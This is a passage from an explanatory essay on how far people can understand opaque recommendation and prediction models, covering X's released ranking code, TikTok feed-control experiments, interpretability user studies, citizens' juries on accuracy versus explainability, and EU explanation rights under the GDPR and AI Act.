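
### What the extra complexity gains

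Early academic results gave little reason to accept this loss of readability. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) examined neural recommenders presented at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could reproduce 12 of them. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked or fitting a linear model, could outperform 11 of the 12. None of the neural recommenders was consistently better than established methods like matrix factorization.

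Those results are old, and they concern academic data sets rather than the very large histories that platforms hold. Platforms can also run live tests, in which some users get the new system and others keep the old one. *DAS* (2025) describes a test on Kuaishou's advertising platform with about 40 million users. Learned item codes raised advertising revenue by 3.48%, and by 8.98% in cases where the system had little history. Of the overall gain, 2.69 percentage points came from adding code-based input variables to conventional ranking models, and 0.79 came from generative recommendation.

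Later tests mostly compare one deep system with another. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that its system earned 3.07% more revenue at Kuaishou than the generative system already in use there. *S²GR* (2026) reports that, in a seven-day test on a large video platform, people spent more time in the app with a new generative model than with an older one. These tests show that developers are still finding improvements, but they don't measure how much worse a well-tuned simple recommender would now perform.

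*S²GR* also compares how well models predict the next item a user will choose, using recorded data from an industrial platform. A transformer called SASRec had the right item among its top ten in 0.88% of cases, compared with 0.56% for GRU4Rec, an older kind of network that reads a history one item at a time. The transformer's rate is more than 50% higher, which matters a lot across millions of users. But its top ten still leaves out the right item more than 99 times out of 100, so a user has little reason to take any single recommendation as evidence that the system understands her.

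A platform can also gain revenue or watch time without serving its users better. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who answered a questionnaire about their values. Researchers compared each person's "For You" feed with the feed of accounts that person followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" when they conflicted with the user's values than when they agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to the system treating every response as interest, even though people often respond to what angers them. A more accurate prediction of Ana's replies could therefore make her feed worse by her own standards.

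### What X's published code explains

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that the trained models were missing, because releasing them or their training data would violate users' privacy. Without the models, nobody outside the company could find out why it had recommended a particular tweet to a particular person.

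Twitter kept the weights in a separate file because it changed them often. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* values a reply at 27 retweets. Bekavac and Mayer value it at 27 likes, which is half as much. Twitter had updated the file once by the time Narayanan wrote, which may explain the difference. In the August 2026 weights, a reply is worth ten likes.

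X updated this code in 2025 and brought in its own language model, Grok, to help moderate, label and rank posts. Bekavac and Mayer audited that version, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back until they found where it came from or reached a missing part. They sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What an outsider can work out | Example |
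|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | Everything the component does | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | The penalty for accounts the viewer doesn't follow, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| Interface only | Which signals it produces, but not how | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
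| Opaque | Only its name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

They found 13 places where working code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The components that filter and rank posts, which matter most to someone in Ana's position, were in the two classes that are hardest to inspect. The release also contained leftover code from 2023 that the newer system never runs, so a reader who didn't check could spend days studying rules that no longer apply.

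In January 2026, X published a new version of its recommendation algorithm, built around a Grok-like transformer, but left out the weights "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that more of the decisions now happen inside networks that even X's engineers can't follow (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

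Hand-written rules are at least visible in the code. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions of the algorithm openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. If a transformer had learned a similar preference from data, nobody could find it by reading the code.

The August 2026 release went much further. X published its weights, its filters and the code that trains Phoenix, along with artificial data and scaled-down settings so that outsiders can run experiments. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists the live model's trained weights among the things X held back. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

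#### What full publication would leave hidden

If X also published the live model and Ana could rerun it on her own history, secrecy would no longer be the obstacle, but the mismatch Burrell described would remain. She could reproduce the 10% chance that she would open the bread video without learning which of her past actions mattered. An attribution method could divide the 10% among those actions, but it would have the same problems as it does with any other deep network.

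A recommendation is also hard to understand because it depends on other people's behavior. X says that a person's negative reaction to a post mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. Ana may therefore be missing a post because strangers with similar habits blocked its author. X could tell her that such people disliked the post, but couldn't show her the evidence without exposing what they did. Even the simple rule about bread tins has this problem, so a more readable model would not remove it.

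A user may also not know the platform's aims for the feed. Narayanan found in the 2023 code that Twitter multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by two to four. This didn't mean two to four times as many readers, since a tweet's reach also depends on how people respond to it. Twitter's page for subscribers mentioned priority for their replies but not for their ordinary tweets. Readers saw such tweets partly because the authors had paid, a fact that a company can disclose in a sentence without publishing any code. The August 2026 weights also reveal some of X's aims, but not why X values a copied link 40 times as much as a like.

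X also introduced a tool called "Under the Hood". According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report, users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file that lists any labels X has applied to their account or posts. This helps authors find out whether X has limited their reach, but it doesn't tell Ana why she saw the bread video.

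### Notes that begin "because you watched"

Some services print a reason next to a recommendation, such as "because you watched" followed by a title. How accurate the reason is depends on the system that made the recommendation. If the service searched for videos similar to that title, the note describes how the recommendation became a candidate. In the example with averaged lists, the note would also explain 0.45 of the score of 0.52. With a transformer that uses a long history, the service could choose the title afterward by finding a similar one the user had watched, and the note would sound just as convincing.

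Even an accurate note about why a video was recommended explains only part of the process. It leaves out how much weight the system gave to different actions, which other videos scored lower, and any boost applied in the last stage. The system might also have recommended the same video to Ana if she had never watched the title mentioned in the note, because she had watched five similar ones.

A developer can test a note by removing the title from the user's history and rerunning the system. If the recommendation stays where it was, the title wasn't necessary for it. Ana can't do this reliably, even if the service lets her delete items from her history, because the pool of candidates changes constantly and chance may affect the results. She would need a second account with exactly the same history for comparison.

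Researchers have built such accounts to study TikTok. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that TikTok's app sends about what an account has watched, then sent the same data from new accounts. These clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, although the feeds weren't identical because of TikTok's randomness. The method can therefore show how an action changes the mix of videos, but not why a particular video appeared.

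### Whether controls change the feed

Kaplan and colleagues used their clones to test TikTok's controls. They first trained an account on a topic by searching for it, watching 25 of the results, and then watching every video on it among the next 200 in the feed. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed for the account trained on cooking, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

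They then cloned a cooking account and had the clones behave in three ways, with two accounts and 400 videos for each:

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos shown | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Pressing the button reduced the share to about the level of an account with no history. In a larger set of 15 experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five. However, the button is easy to miss because TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

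The effect often didn't last when accounts stopped rejecting videos on their topic and began to watch them again. Accounts that had only skipped the videos soon got significantly more of them than accounts that kept skipping, in all five experiments on cooking, four of the five on fitness and two of the five on betting. Such an increase was less common among accounts that had pressed the button, but it still occurred in two of the five experiments on cooking and two of the five on fitness.

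These accounts stopped rejecting the videos and also watched every one they got, so the experiments don't show that unwanted videos return by themselves. They do show that TikTok treats "Not Interested" as evidence that later watching can outweigh, not as an instruction. This matters to someone trying to stay away from betting, but nothing about the button makes it clear.

A control can change a feed without explaining the change. After Ana presses "Not Interested" on the bread video, she may get fewer cooking videos, fewer videos by that author or fewer videos of that length, and she can only guess which of these her click reduced. People who want a feed they can understand may do better with a simpler one. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A list of posts from the accounts Ana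 follows, newest first, would qualify if it used nothing else about her, and she could tell why each post appeared.

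## What people understand, prefer and do with opaque models

Studies generally support the idea that people can better predict what a model will do when it is easy to understand, as a chronological feed is. Researchers have separately tested whether people are also better at following such a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, but neither expectation has held up well.

### Apartment prices with the rule shown or hidden

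*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about an apartment and the same prediction. The researchers varied whether the model used all eight facts or only two (bathrooms and floor area), and whether participants saw its weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-variable model could see that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

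In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model.

People who saw the weights of the small model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than even people who saw no weights, so eight variables were already too many for this task.

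Understanding the small model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the large hidden model followed theirs. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had copied their model's predictions, although people with any model did better than people with none.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistake. The model doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to its prediction even in a one-bedroom apartment. One of the two apartments was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected its inflated prediction less than people who couldn't. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model came closest to its actual price,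 and people who could see the weights were furthest from it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The weights may have distracted people from the odd layout. They also let people work out the model's high figure, and their guess at it stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People who didn't know the weights seem to have assumed the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed lower and started from a better number.

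#### Removing the harm

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved toward the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one. Labeling the hidden model a "human expert" also made no significant difference. This time, visible weights did not make people worse at correcting mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment themselves.

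In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants were warned that an apartment's layout was unusual. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant when there was one.

The harm depends on how the screen presents the model, and designers can avoid it by asking users for their own estimate first or by flagging unusual cases. But showing people the model's weights did not help them correct its mistakes in any of the four experiments.

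We can learn less about deep networks from these results than it might seem, because the hidden model was still linear. The experiments tested the effect of concealing a simple rule, not of using a rule that nobody can read. The researchers also benefited from being able to read the model, since they found the trap for their participants by looking at the weight on bathrooms. A developer who studies a model in advance can use its weights to look for faults, as the doctors did with asthma in the pneumonia model, but a user who has to judge one apartment after another may get little from the same weights.

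### Data scientists with ready-made explanations

Members of the public may not know how to read a model. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested 119 people with experience in machine learning. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One question asked which change in a person's data would reverse the prediction.

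One group worked in an ordinary programming environment and had to make any charts it wanted itself. Two groups received finished charts, one group for an additive model and the other for SHAP values from a black box. The other two received interactive dashboards built on the same two methods.

| Setup | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tools | 59% | 20 minutes |
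| Charts of an additive model | 44% | 4 minutes |
| Charts of SHAP values | 42% | 5 minutes |
| Dashboard with an additive model | 41% | 3 minutes |
| Dashboard with SHAP values | 42% | 5 minutes |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. The groups with tools scored barely higher, though they weren't guessing. They tended to pick answers that looked right from a glance at a chart or fitted common sense, such as that the model predicted a low income because the person had never married. Kaur and colleagues call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

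People who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate, while those who suspected errors in the data tended to be more accurate. The data did contain errors, because the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38. Both correlations were weak, and the researchers treat them as ideas for further tests.

The group without tools still had access to explanations. It had hints that pointed to similar outputs, and its members read more documentation and wrote more of their own code. The experiment therefore compares people who had to work out an explanation themselves with people who were given one. Those who worked it out did better, but they took four to six times as long and needed programming skills that few people who receive a prediction have.

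A newer study suggests that expertise changes how people use explanations more than how well they understand them. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 23 data scientists use SHAP to study a model predicting who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The 11 novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the 12 experts 74.2%, but with so few people and such varied scores, this difference could easily be due to chance. Novices let the SHAP charts guide them, which kept them open to surprises but made it easy to rely on the charts too much. Experts, who started with their own hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively, were more critical but also more rigid.

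### Does the type of model matter to users?

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared black-box and interpretable models in two real policy settings. They tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input variable, and asked them how well they thought they understood the model. Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and the interpretable models were not easier to understand. They suggest that interpretable models may be harder to understand than researchers assume, or that extra information confuses people.

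In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2023), Herm, Heinrich and colleagues found that users' ratings of the explainability of five common types of model did not follow the smooth curve usually shown in diagrams of the trade-off. These ratings are weaker evidence than a test of understanding, since people can think they understand a model when they don't. The finding still counts against charts like DARPA's, which rank models by explainability without asking users.

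### How far these experiments reach

If readable models don't help people, there is little reason to give up any accuracy for them. Grote and Buchholz call this view "pragmatic eliminativism", because it removes the trade-off by denying that one side of it has value. They think the evidence is too weak to support it:

- Participants are usually members of the public or students instead of experts.
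- They work online or in a laboratory, without proper incentives. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for instance, paid a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, whether or not the estimates were good.
- They have never used the model before. Too much information may overwhelm them on the first day but not after six months, so researchers would need to follow the same users over time.

The first objection does not apply to the study by Kaur and colleagues, because all its participants had experience in machine learning. The results also weaken the third objection. People who had used interpretability tools for longer were slightly less likely to be misled by a chart's appearance, but they were no less likely to settle for a plausible answer. But general experience with SHAP isn't the same as months of work with one model.

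Online recruitment has since become less reliable too. Naqvi and colleagues' first call attracted 400 people with high scores on a test of AI literacy. Interviews showed that most of the resulting participants knew less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through trusted networks.

Grote and Buchholz say they would change their minds if several meta-analyses of realistic studies found no benefit from interpretability. Even that evidence might not settle whether explanations help someone like CK. In most of these experiments, people used a model to make or check predictions about something other than themselves, such as an apartment. A refused applicant wants to find a mistake in her data or learn what she could change, and an explanation could help her do that even if it doesn't help people make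 predictions.

### What people say they want

People say they value explanations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first, 170 people rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 uses, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organizing pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. Representative samples in both countries gave average ratings of about 3.7.

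Explanations mattered more to people when the stakes were high and when the AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines. The system's accuracy made little difference. For systems that were 60% to 90% accurate, the average rating never fell below 3.72.

The researchers then asked people to choose a point on a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". In two studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, the average was on the accurate side of the midpoint, at −0.36 and −0.32. People favored accuracy even more under high stakes and scarcity, the situations in which they had said explanations mattered most. These effects were extremely small in the larger study.

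These averages don't show a strong preference. By the reported statistics, they are only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so individual answers varied widely. Averages this close to the middle are also odd, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless no matter how explainable it is. Real developers don't face a choice like the one on this slider. Nussberger and colleagues also admit that their definition of accuracy stressed mistakes, which may have made accuracy sound more important.

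Officials can use opacity as an excuse. When a plan for Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, the people responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", though it was a fairly simple formula that someone had written by hand.

### Two citizens' juries

A slider records a quick reaction. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report what people chose after days of discussion. In February 2019, two juries of 18 members of the public met for five days each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. They heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations, then considered three systems:

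- System A follows if-then rules that experts wrote. It is right 75% of the time, which is worse than a human expert, and can explain its decisions fully.
- System B is a random forest. It is right 85% of the time, about as often as a human expert, and can say which input variables matter but not how.
- System C is a deep network. It is right 95% of the time and gives no explanation.

The jurors voted separately on four possible uses of the systems: diagnosing strokes, ranking kidney patients by their risk of rejecting a transplant, choosing job applicants to interview, and selecting people accused of minor crimes for a rehabilitation program instead of prosecution.

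| Use | System A | System B | System C | Jurors who called an explanation "very important" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 4 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 1 |
| Hiring | 7 | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 17 |

System C therefore won 86% and 92% of the votes in the two medical cases, but only 25% for hiring and 22% for criminal justice. The two juries voted alike except on hiring, where the Manchester jurors split evenly among the systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B.

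In the medical cases, jurors talked about saving lives, wasting fewer kidneys and freeing doctors for other work. They noted that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached a diagnosis. One juror compared a transplant to a lottery win, where people need to know that they won, but not the order in which the balls came up. Some jurors still worried that doctors might lose skills by relying on a machine, and that the kidney data would contain little information about patients who had been too ill to receive a transplant.

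For hiring, the jurors thought accuracy mattered less because there isn't always one best person for a job. They wanted rejected applicants to learn something that would help them next time. In the criminal case, they thought an explanation would show people what to work on, and they doubted that AI could judge something as abstract as the chance of reoffending. They also expected the data to contain more human bias in these two cases, and thought an explanation would help people find it. (A few argued the opposite, that AI could correct the bias of individual officers.)

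These reasons suggest that people want an explanation when the person affected can do something with it. An unsuccessful job applicant can use one when applying again, whereas a stroke patient needs treatment. The juries did not discuss credit, but it resembles hiring in this respect. This would also explain why the jurors cared so much about explanations in criminal justice, where the stakes are high, even though high stakes led Nussberger and colleagues' participants to favor accuracy.

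The witnesses may have influenced the result. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports stroke survivors. In the other two, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruiters, but not from anyone it might reject.

The accuracy levels were invented too. *Project explAIn* (2019), a report by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, which helped commission the juries, acknowledges that some experts consider the trade-off artificial. The designers wanted a clear choice, so they set a 20-percentage-point gap in accuracy between the system with full explanations and the one with none. Measured gaps on tabular data are usually much smaller. The jurors who chose System C gave up explanations for a large gain in accuracy, so we can't tell from their votes whether they would have done the same for one or two points.

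### Is proven accuracy enough?

The jurors' votes on medicine match a position that the philosopher Alex John London defended in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. The argument has five steps:

1. The most powerful machine learning methods gain accuracy at the expense of people's access to what the model has learned.
2. Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood.
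3. Theories about how a treatment works are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the treatment is safe.
4. Careful testing can show that something works without showing why.
5. If such testing shows that an opaque tool is accurate and reliable for a particular purpose, doctors can be justified in using it. Insisting on a less accurate tool that they can explain would then harm patients.

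Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard defend interpretability in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022). They mainly challenge the assumption that an accurate tool will benefit patients. A tool helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it, and doctors may prefer a less accurate tool that they can interpret. Even if that preference were mistaken, it would give developers a reason to build the interpretable tool. They add that the doctors may be right, because the benefit to patients depends on how doctors and patients interpret the output. In reply to critics who had called the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice", they argue that the preference for accurate black boxes could be one too.

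There is some evidence for the point about adoption. In a survey of 170 physicians cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% preferred explainable AI. But the physicians weren't asked how much accuracy they would give up for it, and people's answers can change when they have to choose between the two.

The claim that doctors would use an interpretable tool better is harder to support. The apartment experiments found no such benefit and sometimes harm, although they did not involve doctors or medical tasks. Hatherley and colleagues need evidence that clinicians make better decisions with an interpretable model than with a more accurate opaque one.

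London's argument also has a weak point, since a test can differ from the way people will use the tool, as it did with the pneumonia network. London can correctly reply that a proper trial would test the new policy instead of the old records, but such a trial might have revealed the asthma problem through patients' deaths, whereas a doctor could find it in the additive model by looking at a chart. The first step also matters, because insisting on a readable model does patients little harm where it is nearly as accurate.

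The comparison with aspirin is less helpful in CK's case. A trial can justify a treatment by showing that it helps patients on average, and each patient can usually refuse it. CK could not refuse her score, and she could not have learned from its average accuracy whether the firm had the right data about her.

### What the law counts as an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. The regulation mentions a right to such an explanation only in a recital, an introductory note that isn't binding. Van der Veer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that lawmakers had removed this right from the binding articles.

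The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in CK's case in 2025. It derived a right to an explanation from the binding words about "meaningful information". The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her a formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims trade secrecy, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the firm's interests against hers.

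The ruling doesn't require a model that people can understand. A lender with a black box can change an applicant's data, run the model again and report the new result, even if nobody at the company knows how the model works.

That makes the Court's suggestion practical, but it leaves the lender a lot of discretion, because several changes may each reverse the same decision. The lender could truthfully tell CK that a higher income would have changed the result, but leave out what she needed to know, that correcting an old address would also have changed it.

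#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second right. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organization that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, this right can apply when an employee makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

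The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, the category that Article 86 relies on.

Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses in one of the Act's lists, which includes credit scoring, hiring and parts of criminal justice. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device is generally classed as high-risk under a different provision, which Article 86 doesn't mention. The right to an explanation therefore covers roughly the kinds of decision the jurors wanted explained, and leaves out much of the medical AI that most of them were willing to accept without an explanation.
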